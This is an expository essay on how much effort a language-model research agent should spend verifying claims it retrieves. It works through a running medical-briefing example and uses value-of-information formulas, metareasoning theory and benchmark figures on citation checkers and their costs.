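# How much an AI agent should check each claim it retrieves

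## Retrieved claims and the ways an agent can check them

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It can search the web, open a document, run code or save a note, then read the result and choose its next step. Many assistants that write research reports with citations work this way. They read far more than they can check, and some of what they read is false, out of date or garbled, so an agent or its builder needs a way to decide which statements to check and how thoroughly.

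A retrieved claim is a statement that an agent takes from a web page, document, tool result or stored note and may rely on. A check is one action that tests a claim. Verification effort is what it takes to check one claim, in model calls, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill for). An agent's verification policy is the rule that sets the effort for each claim, whether a person wrote the rule or the model learned it in training.

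Suppose an agent is writing a short briefing for doctors about a medicine. It took the maximum dose, 40 mg a day, from a hospital web page and the founding year of the medicine's maker, 1987, from a business directory. It also took a claim from a news story that the medicine halved mortality in a new trial. These look much the same in the agent's notes, where each is one sentence with one link. But a wrong dose could injure someone, a wrong founding year would hardly matter, and the trial result is both important and surprising.

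### How a claim gets from a page into an answer

The basic technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A model's own knowledge is limited to its training data, and it tends to make things up about obscure subjects, so RAG gives it text to work from. A search component, the retriever, typically converts the user's question and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers, selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's input. The model then uses those passages to write its answer. In the original form of RAG, the search happens only once, as Mishra, Niroula and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field. If the retriever selects the wrong passages, the model cannot search again.

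Agents can. Mishra and colleagues write the process as a loop over a working memory, $M_t$, which at first contains only the user's question. At each step the model chooses an action: retrieve something, reason, call another tool, or stop. If it retrieves, the result $o_t$ simply joins the memory:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{o_t\}$$

When the model stops, it writes the answer from whatever is in memory. The update has no term for whether $o_t$ is true, so a passage enters memory because a search returned it. Testing the passage takes a further action, at a step the model could instead use to search for something else or finish.

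The agent can then put the 40 mg figure in the briefing, where a reader can at least follow the link. It can save the figure in a note and retrieve it weeks later, perhaps without the link. Or it can act on the figure, for example by filling in a prescribing form, and the figure may then have an effect before anyone reads it.

Larger systems divide the work among several agents, and a claim can change as it passes between them. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source research systems in which, roughly, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. They checked whether each sampled sentence followed from what that particular agent had received and kept the right citations. When one system, MS-Agent, summarised a single page, the error rate was 0.9%. In another,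 Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher summarised all the results of a query together, and the error rate was 62.0%. For the notes of AI-Q's researcher, it was 70.8%. These rates are rough, because a model did the grading and matched human labels on only 76% of a 50-sentence test. Still, the gap between one page and several is very large, so a claim in an agent's notes may differ a good deal from the claim on the page.

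### Three different questions

People use "verified" to mean three different things: that the cited page supports the claim, that the claim is true, or that the agent's final answer is right.

A citation can be accurate even though the claim is false. The hospital page might give 40 mg, for example, but date from before the regulator lowered the limit to 20 mg. The claim can also be true but unsupported by its citation, as when the limit is 40 mg but the linked page is about the medicine's side effects. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that research agents often provide working links to relevant pages that do not support the claim. Even if the claim is true and the linked page supports it, the briefing can be wrong, because 40 mg is the limit for healthy adults and the doctor asked about patients with kidney failure.

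Researchers have known for some time that a source can support a claim that is false. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) prefers the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because many systems never assess the evidence itself. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports written by agents, still uses the name "Claim Factuality" for the share of claims that are supported, meaning that the cited document clearly and directly includes their core facts. A report that faithfully cited false pages would get a perfect score on that measure, although *DEER* scores the reliability of sources separately.

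A checker's accuracy depends partly on which question it asks the model. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checks the premises in peer reviews of scientific papers. Some premises concern the paper, such as whether it reports a certain result. Others are general knowledge, such as whether a method is a standard point of comparison. The system sorts the premises first, then asks whether those about the paper are true according to the paper, and whether the general-knowledge ones are true. Without the sorting, it gave low scores to general-knowledge premises, and its AUROC on a set of machine-learning reviews fell modestly, from 61.8 to 58.8. AUROC here is the chance, times 100, that a randomly chosen bad comment looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 50 is guessing.

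The final answer needs its own test, because checking individual citations won't reveal a wrong conclusion drawn from correct evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes a benchmark called ForeSci on which agents cite correct evidence and still forecast the wrong research object.

### The kinds of check, from cheap to costly

The easiest check is to reread the passage, which takes only a little more computation because the passage is already in the agent's memory. Rereading catches copying errors, such as a wrong unit or a dropped qualifier like "in adults". It cannot catch errors made before the agent received the passage. If the passage is another agent's summary, rereading only lets the agent compare its sentence with that summary.

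Next, the agent can open the cited page. This exposes invented references, dead links and sentences that mean something else in context. It won't catch an error on the page itself or the outdated 40 mg figure in our example.

For that, the agent has to trace the claim to its primary source, where the information originated. For the dose this is the official label, for the founding year a company register, and for the trial the journal article or registry entry. In the trial's case, the agent might find that mortality halved only in one subgroup, which the news story left out. It will not learn from this check that the trial was badly run or that someone made up the data.

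Independent sources can help an agent check a claim. Sources are independent if their errors do not share a common origin, so ten news stories based on one press release count as one source. To check a drug's dose, for example, the agent could compare labels from two countries. A new trial may not have any independent confirmation yet, in which case the agent has to decide how to interpret the lack of it.

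Models can give too much weight to a missing database match. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models spot faulty bibliographic references. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the good ones. With access to three databases, it caught 96.7% but wrongly flagged 47.8%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as any one database had no match. Kim and colleagues also applied fixed rules to lookups in the same databases. Flagging a reference when any database had no match caught 84% of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 73% of the good ones. Flagging only when all three had no match reduced those figures to 25% and 5%. One database they had meant to use refused every request during the test, and a careless checker would read a refusal as "no such paper".

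An agent can also check a claim by recomputing it, which often takes less work than finding independent sources. If 24 of 400 untreated patients died and 12 of 400 treated patients died, then mortality did halve, from 6% to 3%. The calculation also shows that the medicine saved three patients in a hundred, which is worth including in the briefing. Recomputing catches bad arithmetic and wrong denominators, but it can't confirm that the counts of 24 and 12 deaths are correct.

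Finally, the agent can ask a person. A pharmacist may know that nobody prescribes the full 40 mg to the elderly, even if the label allows it. People can also reach unpublished records and notice that the question itself was wrong. But they are slow, and even experts make mistakes. Guo and colleagues estimate that a professional fact-check takes several hours or days, although some claims are much easier. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of machine-written misinformation, uses a scale of effort that runs from claims someone can debunk within a minute to claims that need experts and may not be checkable even then.

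### What a check costs

Han and colleagues wanted to check every claim in long reports, so they worked to lower the cost. Only 62.5% of the claims that needed outside evidence had their own citation. For the rest, their program finds the earlier sentence that the claim depends on and uses its citation, which raises coverage to about 91%. It then splits each cited page into chunks of about 1,000 tokens, keeps the two most relevant ones, and gives a small model up to 20 claims about the same page in a single call. This costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims. Checking claims one by one against full pages costs $12.84 and gets the same score of 87.25 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

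The 95-cent check gave the right verdict on 77.0% of the claims that people had labelled. The cited page supported 82 of those claims and failed to support five. The check got about 20 wrong, and since only five claims were unsupported, at least 15 of its errors must have been supported claims that it marked as unsupported. It did better, at 88.5%, on a test set with deliberately altered claims. It seems decent at detecting a changed number, but it seems to flag ordinary paraphrases somewhat too often.

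Even a strong model that reads the whole source can misjudge a claim. On the language-processing reviews that Song and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 scored 63.2 for accuracy, on the scale where guessing scores 50. Expert reviewers had made the errors in this test, so they were presumably harder to catch than most. Most of the cost of such a check comes from the reading, since the median comment had 17 words and the median paper 8,500 tokens. Song and colleagues had a large model restate each comment without seeing the paper, then had a cheap model read the paper and output only a probability, at $0.0015 per comment. This approach scored 63.0 and cost about half as much in total as having GPT-5.5 read everything.

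Running a new web search costs more. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a cost of $1 per 100 claims for its own system and $3 for GPT-4o with web search. Testing a whole answer costs even more. In *FineVerify* (2026), a single attempt at a hard search question cost $0.11 on average, and making four attempts and checking them part by part cost $0.45.

| What the check tests | Source | Cost per 1,000 | Median delay for one |
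|---|---|---|---|
| Cited page supports claim (excerpts, groups of 20) | Han and colleagues | $0.95 | – |
| Cited page supports claim (full page, one by one) | Han and colleagues | $12.84 | – |
| Reference is genuine (one model call) | Kim and colleagues | $0.17–5.00 | 1–19 seconds |
| Reference is genuine (model with lookups) | Kim and colleagues | $3.42–13.25 | 6–10 seconds |
| Claim holds up in a web search | *ClaimCheck* | $10–30 | – |
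| Answer meets every part of the question (includes making four attempts) | *FineVerify* | $450 | – |

The figures come from different models and years, and some are estimates from list prices, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

Han and colleagues manually split two reports into 728 claims, an average of 364 per report. Checking 364 claims would cost about 35 cents with their cheapest method, $4.67 against full pages, and $4 to $11 by web search. At six to ten seconds per claim, checking them one after another would take between 38 minutes and an hour. Running the checks in parallel would take less time but cost the same. By comparison, the search-equipped models in *MedProbeBench* (2026) took 35 to 114 seconds to complete a whole medical guideline task, at 15 cents or less. A person spending five minutes on each claim would need 30 hours.

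Five dollars is not much for a medical briefing, and prices may well fall, so I would not argue against checking everything because of what the cheap checks cost. But those checks mostly test whether the page supports the claim, so they would miss the outdated dose. Tracing primary sources and asking pharmacists 364 times would cost far more. False alarms also add up. If a check wrongly flags even 5% of true claims, a report with 364 true claims would come back with about 18 flags, each needing a closer look.

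### From fixed pipelines to agents that choose

Older fact-checking systems fixed the amount of effort in advance. In the standard design that Guo and colleagues describe, one component selects claims worth checking, a second retrieves evidence, and a third gives a verdict, sometimes with a justification. The first component skipped statements like "water is wet", but every claim it selected received the same number of searches, however hard it was to check. Most of these systems also relied on a source presumed to be trustworthy, such as Wikipedia, so they could treat a claim as true if the source supported it.

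One replacement is a cascade, in which a check that takes little compute goes first and a more intensive one handles the remaining claims. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) calls checking against every full document "cost-prohibitive and noise-sensitive". It uses a small model to accept claims that the model is more than 99% sure the evidence supports, and sends the rest to a larger model. Another replacement is to let the agent decide how much to check, as in FIRE, a fact-checking system in which the model chooses after each search whether to answer or search again.

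If the medical agent always ran five searches per claim, it would search as many times for the founding year as for the dose. An agent that chooses how much to check could skip the year and go straight to the official label for the dose. To choose well, it has to weigh the effort each check takes against how likely the claim is to be false, how much harm the error would do, and how likely the check is to catch it.

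## When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent relies on every claim it retrieves except those a check flags, which it drops. Whether the check is worth running depends on six numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is false, and $L$ the loss from relying on a false claim. The check flags a share $d$ of false claims (its detection rate) and a share $f$ of true claims (its false-alarm rate). Dropping a true claim loses $M$, because the briefing then lacks something useful. Running the check costs $c$, measured in the same unit as $L$ and $M$.

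With probability $pd$ the claim is false and the check catches it, which saves $L$. With probability $(1-p)f$ the claim is true and the check flags it anyway, which loses $M$. Otherwise the check raises no flag, and the agent relies on the claim just as it would have done without checking. So the expected gain from running the check and obeying it is

$$G = pdL - (1-p)fM - c$$

One example is the maximum dose from the medical briefing, with $p = 0.05$, $d = 0.8$, $f = 0.05$, $M = 100$ and $L = 1{,}000$. On average, the check saves $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000 = 40$ and loses $0.95 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 4.75$ to false alarms. The average net gain is 35.25, so the check is worth running at any cost below that.

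Suppose the briefing also says that the medicine's maker runs a free helpline for doctors. If this is false, a doctor wastes a phone call, so let $L = 10$. If it is true and the agent drops it, doctors lose a useful contact, so $M$ stays at 100. The check now saves only 0.4 and still loses 4.75. The gain is −4.35 even if the check is free, so an agent that acts on its result does harm on average. With these error rates, acting on the result helps only when $L$ is above about 119.

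A flag is weak evidence when false claims are rare. Of 10,000 claims like these, 500 are false, and the check flags 400 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 true ones, so only 46% of the flagged claims are false. Dropping every flagged claim therefore removes more true claims than false ones, which is worthwhile for claims about doses but not for claims about helplines.

### When most flags are wrong

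The rates in that example are invented and fairly favorable to the check. HALLMARK, the test of citation verifiers described earlier, provides measured rates. In its main test set, 54% of the references were faulty, and about 71% of GPT-5.1's flags were right. A real reference list has far fewer faulty entries. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic figure for papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, 20 of 1,000 references would be faulty. GPT-5.1, working from memory, would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 403 of the 980 good ones, so only 4% of its flags would be right.

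The table gives rates for four language models and for bibtex-updater, a rule-based program. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so its rates are probably better than they would be on an independent test. The last column, calculated from the formula with $p = 0.02$ and $c = 0$, shows how many times worse it must be to rely on a faulty reference than to drop a good one before it is worth dropping the references that a checker flags.

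| Verifier | Faulty references caught | Good references flagged | Flags that are right, 2% faulty | Flags that are right, 5% faulty | $L/M$ needed, 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 46.0% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 33.4% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 23.6% | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 9.7% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 38 |

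The share of references that are made up may be even lower than 2%. The company GPTZero found made-up references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. That is about 1% of papers, and the share of references would be much lower, although GPTZero may have missed some. If 0.5% of references were made up, under 3% of Opus 4.7's flags would be right. If 30% were made up, which could be true of a list that a model wrote from memory, 72% of the flags would be right.

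Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more than half of the faulty references, but its flags are right more often than any other model's. By the formula, it gains more than Opus 4.7 until $L$ reaches about 12 times $M$. Above that, Opus gains more because a missed fake matters more than the extra false alarms. Kim and colleagues suggest DeepSeek-V3.2 as one option for people who mainly want to catch everything. Their results hardly support this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught slightly more (91.6%) and wrongly flagged 16.1%. Price might be a reason to choose DeepSeek, but someone has to check all its flags.

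$M$ depends on what happens to a flagged item. An agent loses very little by swapping one good reference for another, but a conference does real damage if it rejects a paper over a false alarm. ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, ran an automatic checker and rejected papers over made-up references. It acted only on confirmed cases and reported a significant false-alarm rate.

Having a flagged claim confirmed is often better than dropping it. Suppose the agent sends every flagged claim to a pharmacist who is always right, at a cost of $h$ per claim. The check flags 8.75% of claims in the invented example, so the gain for the dose becomes $40 - 0.0875h - c$. This is better than dropping flagged doses if $h$ is less than about 54. For the helpline, $h$ would have to be less than about 4.6 for even a free first check to be worthwhile.

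### Why free information should never hurt

The helpline result seems to contradict a well-known theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by probability. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct relative to its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the answer back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good also counted consulting one's own records as an observation, so the theorem covers an agent rereading its notes as well as one searching the web.

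The proof is short. Without a check, the agent picks whichever option has the lower expected loss, relying on the claim or dropping it:

$$\min\{pL,\ (1-p)M\}$$

With a free check, it can pick again after each result, so its expected loss is

$$\min\{pdL,\ (1-p)fM\} + \min\{p(1-d)L,\ (1-p)(1-f)M\}$$

The first term covers the case where the check flags the claim, and the second covers the case where the claim passes. The second expression can never be larger than the first, because the agent could always ignore the result and make the same choice in both cases. For the dose, the check lowers the expected loss from 50 to 14.75, the same reduction of 35.25 as before. For the helpline, the expected loss is 0.5 with or without the check. After a flag, the expected loss is 4.6 if the agent relies on the helpline claim and 54 if it drops it, so the agent should keep the claim and ignore the flag.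 The free check is then worth nothing, but it does no harm. The −4.35 comes entirely from obeying every flag.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains that the proof assumes the observation is free and doesn't change the world or the available options. He illustrates the second assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs to light it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to test it. An agent would make the same mistake if it submitted a prescribing form to test whether the form accepts 40 mg.

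The other assumption is that the agent knows it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines two people who should not want the information because they don't meet this condition. One is a prisoner who expects a mind-controlling worm to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst option.

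*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a short essay, disputes the theorem even for well-behaved reasoners. In one case, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first read a summary that names the villain. The summary is free, but it would spoil the novel. In another, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she predicts a person will take. Left alone, the person gets the dollar. Someone then offers a note that is 90% reliable about which box holds it. Anyone who reads the note will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. The first case arguably breaks the theorem's assumption that looking leaves the options unchanged, and the second requires someone to have arranged the boxes around a prediction. Neither case is a concern for the medical agent, because the official dose limit is the same whether or not the agent looks it up.

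Language-model agents break the assumption that checks are free, and they also seem to break the assumption that the agent updates correctly on the results. For example, GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference after any missing database match. If 2% of references were faulty, the extra fakes it caught with database access would make up for the extra false alarms only if missing a fake were about 25 times as bad as dropping a good reference. With the same lookups, a better reasoner would have given a single missing match less weight.

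How a model receives information greatly affects its accuracy. With bibtex-updater as an optional tool, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 47.0% of good references. When Kim and colleagues instead ran the program on every reference and put its output in the prompt, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged only 14.4%, but it also caught fewer fakes (84.3%, down from 98.0%) and gave no verdict on 7% of the references. In a third design, the program settled the references it could and GPT-5.1 investigated only the remaining fifth, which caught 97.4% of fakes and wrongly flagged 3.9% of good references. These results benefit from the program's built-in advantage on the test. Even at the third design's rates, if 2% of references were faulty, about two in three flags would be wrong.

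### The value of information

The value of a check's information is the amount by which the check would reduce the expected loss if it were free. A perfect check, with no misses or false alarms, would remove the whole expected loss, so its value, $\min\{pL, (1-p)M\}$, is the upper limit for any check. The table varies $L$ and keeps the other numbers from the dose example.

| $L$ | Best choice without a check | Value of the example check | Value of a perfect check |
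|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rely on the claim | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | Rely on the claim | 35.25 | 50 |
| 1,900 | Either | 71.25 | 95 |
| 5,000 | Drop the claim | 40.25 | 95 |
| 20,000 | Drop the claim | 0 | 95 |

In the bottom row, where $L = 20{,}000$, the check can't change the agent's decision. It misses a fifth of false claims, so the agent should leave the claim out even if it passes. A more thorough check could change the decision. With $d = 0.99$ and the same false-alarm rate, its value would be 80.25. When the stakes are this high, the agent has reason to trace the official label or ask a pharmacist, since a quick look at the cited page would add little.

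The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard worked out this way of pricing information in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either number. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to the expected profit, whereas learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is worth much more to know, even though its range is only twice as wide, because the company can then bid just below it.

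Learning both facts would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. The same can happen with retrieved claims. Learning that patients with kidney failure need a lower dose may not change the briefing unless the agent also learns that the doctor treats such patients. An agent that valued each check separately might run neither.

Howard also warned against measuring information by probabilities alone. In the sense used in communications engineering, news of losing all one's money on the stock market carries as much information as news of having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) makes this point precise for choosing computations. It shows that the reduction in uncertainty matches the value for the decision under one particular way of scoring predictions, but not in general. So an agent should not simply check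 whatever it is least sure of. If there is a 50% chance that the founding year is wrong but the error would cause a loss of only 1, a perfect check is worth at most 0.5. A perfect check of the dose is worth 50, even though the agent is 95% sure of it.

The most accurate check is often not worth its cost. James Matheson returned to the bidding problem in a 1968 paper, now with values in dollars, and compared ways for the company to estimate its cost. Without any analysis, the expected profit was $281,250. Building a prototype would reveal the cost exactly and raise the expected profit by $10,417, but it would cost $20,000. A complete analysis would add $3,472 and cost $3,000. The best option was a rough simulation with three random samples, which would add $2,270 and cost $1,450. A fourth or fifth sample would add less than the $350 it cost.

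### Looking more than one check ahead

An agent can usually run several checks, and the result of one may affect whether the next is worthwhile. This makes checking a problem in metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that reasoning means working out what to do, while metareasoning means working out how to decide. In the theory Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1990, an agent selects computations to maximise the reward from the resulting decisions minus the cost of the computations. For the medical agent, a computation could be rereading a passage or running a search.

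Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat this as a decision problem of its own. At each step the agent either pays $c$ for another computation or stops and takes the action that looks best. If it stops after $N$ computations with results $S_N$, and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected value of action $i$ given those results, then a policy is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right]$$

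They prove that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by $c$. If a check costs 1, that limit is 50 checks for the dose. For the helpline it is half a check, so the agent should not start, because starting would mean running at least one. The limit applies only to the average, and in some problems an unlucky run of conflicting results can make it right to continue for a very long time.

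Finding the best policy is hard, so a common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last. This can go badly wrong. Suppose the news story also includes the claim that insurers cover the medicine, and let $L = 100$, with everything else as before. If one check flags the claim, it is 46% likely to be false. Relying on it then has an expected loss of 46 and dropping it has one of 54, so the agent would keep the claim whatever the check showed. The shortcut therefore assigns the check no value, and the agent never starts checking.

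But suppose it can run a second check with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first one's. After two flags, the claim is 93% likely to be false, and the agent should clearly drop it. The plan to run one check, then a second only if the first raises a flag, has a gain before costs of

$$pd^2L - (1-p)f^2M = 3.2 - 0.24 = 2.96$$

The plan takes 1.09 checks on average, so it is worthwhile as long as each check costs less than about 2.7. The shortcut fails to show this because no single result is enough to change the decision.

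Hay and colleagues show that an agent that looks only one computation ahead may stop too early, but never continues when the best policy would stop. It can stop too early because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. An agent can therefore trust a one-check calculation that favours checking. If the calculation favours stopping, the agent should also consider whether two or three agreeing results would change its decision.

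A second check needs to avoid repeating the first one's errors. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive that when the errors are independent, each check the claim passes multiplies the odds that it is false by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. Repetition therefore helps whenever the check flags false claims more often than true ones. In the running example, one pass lowers the chance of a false claim from 5% to 1.1%, and a second lowers it to 0.2%. A second search that finds the same press release doesn't provide this benefit, because both results share the same error.

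The shortcut can still do well in practice. Russell and Wefald showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that it fails in general, but their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions the same way, while examining far fewer of them. Trying to do the metareasoning perfectly may be worse than skipping it, because the extra calculation can take more computation than it saves. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a moderate amount can beat both extremes. An agent that uses several thousand tokens to decide whether to run a two-cent search has probably spent more on the decision than it could save.

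### Deciding with rough estimates

The agent has to estimate $p$ and $L$. Nobody has measured the probability that a particular hospital page is out of date, or how much harm the error would do. Later sections discuss how to make these estimates. Here we only need to know how far off they can be before the decision changes.

In the dose example, a free check is still worth doing if any one of the four estimates is wrong by a factor of seven. If only one is wrong, $p$ could really be 0.7%, $L$ could be 120, the check could catch only 10% of false claims, or the false-alarm rate could be 40%. But several smaller errors can add up. If $p$, $L$ and $d$ are all half of what the agent believed, the gain falls from 35.25 to about 0.1. An agent that is generally too pessimistic about web pages and too trusting of its checks could make all three errors at once.

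Close calls are easy to get wrong, but they matter less. With $L = 150$, acting on the example check's result gains 1.25 before costs. If $L$ is really 90, it loses 1.15. Both amounts are small compared with the gain of 35 on the dose, so an agent that gets the clear cases right has most of the benefit. This reasoning applies to one claim at a time, though, and small losses over hundreds of claims would add up.

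The agent can rule out some checks without knowing how accurate they are. If the agent would otherwise rely on the claim, no check can be worth more than $pL$. If $pL$ is 0.5 for the helpline and a pharmacist's time costs 30, asking the pharmacist isn't worth it, however accurate the pharmacist is. This would still be true if $p$ were ten times higher, because $pL$ would be only 5.

Comparisons between verifiers are also fairly robust. Kim and colleagues reworded their prompt in four ways for four models. Rewording alone moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed the models' ranking. Ranking verifiers by the share of their flags that are right also gives the same order for any value of $p$. An agent's builder can therefore choose between two similar verifiers without knowing how common false claims are, but the relative sizes of $L$ and $M$ still matter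 if one verifier catches more false claims and the other raises fewer false alarms.

The decision to act on a single flag is much less secure. Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate was 7.2% when Kim and colleagues ran it in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same model name. GPT-5.1's rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on a separate set of references that included papers from 2024 and 2025. If the false-alarm rate doubles, the minimum $L$ at which acting on the flag is worthwhile also doubles. For a rare error with moderate stakes, that can easily reverse the decision, making it safer to confirm the flag than to act on it.

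Sometimes the builder can measure the rates in advance. Zhao and colleagues did this for GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, in which one wrong step spoils everything after it. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and having it check a result cost 0.874 times as much as a step. If the agent checks after every $k$ steps and redoes the whole stretch when it finds an error, the cheapest interval is

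$$k^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{c^2 + 4c/\beta} - c\right)$$

where $c$ is the cost of a check relative to a step, $\beta = -\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step. This comes to 3.8. On 100 new chains, checking every four steps was indeed the cheapest policy that met the reliability target, with one failure and an average cost equal to 25.2 model calls, just as they had forecast. The errors did not fit the formula's assumptions very well, since some steps were much harder than others, but a single average rate was good enough to choose the interval.

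That case was favourable because a program recomputed each stretch exactly, so the check made no mistakes. No such program exists for a mortality claim in a news story, but a builder could hand-label a few hundred claims of the kind the agent usually retrieves, run the check on them, and get usable values of $p$, $d$ and $f$ for that kind.

Improving an estimate also takes resources. Matheson suggested calculating what it would be worth to improve a prior probability, instead of wondering whether the probability is good or bad. If the example check costs 1, the agent should run it on the dose for any $L$ between about 144 and 8,925. An agent that puts $L$ between 500 and 5,000 therefore has no reason to narrow that range before running the check.

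## Stakes and how models respond to them

The stakes of a claim are how much worse the outcome would be if the claim were false and the agent relied on it rather than leaving it out. This is $L$ in the previous section's value formula. For example, if the medicine's limit is really 20 mg, a doctor who trusts the briefing may prescribe twice that, while a doctor who finds no dose in the briefing will look it up.

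To judge a claim's stakes, an agent has to add up the losses that would follow if the claim were wrong. A claim about a serious topic can still have low stakes. The briefing might mention that the mortality trial enrolled its first patient in March, but no doctor will treat a patient differently if it was April. Prominence is a poor guide too, since the number most dangerous to get wrong may be in a footnote about kidney failure. Counting the conclusions that rest on a claim also misleads when some matter much more than others. Five sentences of company history may depend on the founding year and only one sentence on the dose, but a wrong dose could do far more harm.

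Alarming language is also easy to mistake for high stakes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to recognise high-stakes conversations. A much simpler program that only counted words sorted 88.9% of the training examples correctly. It associated words like "crisis" and "emergency" with high stakes, and "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" with low stakes. But a claim such as "The maximum dose is 40 mg a day" can be high-stakes without containing any of these words.

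### Irreversible steps and harm to other people

An error does less damage if someone catches it in time. Let $H$ be the harm if nobody does, $r$ the chance that somebody does, and $K$ the cost of putting the error right. Then

$$L = (1-r)H + rK$$

Suppose a wrong dose does 10,000 units of harm if the patient takes it and 10 units if a pharmacist catches it first. If the pharmacist catches 90% of wrong doses, the stakes are 1,009. With the same claim and the same evidence, the stakes rise to 10,000 if the agent sends the order to an automatic dispenser and nobody checks it.

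Stakes therefore depend on what the agent is about to do with a claim, and they can rise sharply at a step that nobody can undo, which makes that step a natural place for a check. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested programs that examine an agent's action before it takes effect. For typed computer commands, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. For file edits, a policy of refusing when unsure let through one unnoticed wrong edit in 8,320 trials. A refusal is a nuisance, but someone can try again. These programs only test whether an action is valid, so a valid order for 40 mg would pass even if the dose were wrong.

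The person who asks a question is often not the one harmed by a wrong answer. A hiker may accept some risk to get a quick answer about a route, but a doctor in a hurry can't accept it on a patient's behalf. Sometimes the person at risk is the subject of the claim. If a briefing wrongly reports that a researcher lost her medical licence, it harms her even if she never sees it. An agent that estimated stakes from its users' complaints would miss this harm.

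### Should effort rise with stakes?

The argument that it should has four premises:

1. Checks cost something, so the agent can't run every check on every claim.
2. Catching a false claim saves the loss that relying on it would have caused.
3. Some available check separates true claims from false ones well enough to change what the agent does.
4. Higher stakes don't make the claim less likely to be false, the check more costly or false alarms more harmful.

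If all four hold, each extra unit of $L$ adds $pd$ to the gain from a check, so the agent should be willing to put more effort into checking claims with higher stakes.

The fourth premise is only roughly true. More people have probably proofread the dose on a hospital page than the founding year in a business directory. But stakes can vary much more than error rates, so they usually matter more, as in the earlier comparison between the dose and a doubtful founding year.

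The third premise can fail completely. Suppose a source says the medicine is safe to take for twenty years, when it has been on sale for only three. The stakes are very high, but nobody has twenty years of data. A search would find the same reassuring pages whether the claim was true or false, so its value is zero for any $L$. An agent that scaled its effort only to the stakes would waste most of its budget here. The agent should search just enough to find out that the evidence doesn't exist, then say so in the briefing or leave the claim out.

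A claim can also be false without affecting a decision. For *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed eight members of two British fact-checking teams in late 2021. One had just written about a television show on which speakers urged people to get vaccinated, claiming that 90% of COVID patients in hospital were unvaccinated. The real figure was about 36%. The advice was still right, so the fact-checker thought the potential for harm was fairly low, but considered the claim worth checking because it had been on national television. The stakes of that figure are close to zero for a viewer deciding whether to get vaccinated, but they could be high for a hospital planning its wards.

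Very high stakes can also settle a decision whatever the available check finds, as with the dose at $L = 20{,}000$ in the previous section. In that case, only a better check is worth running.

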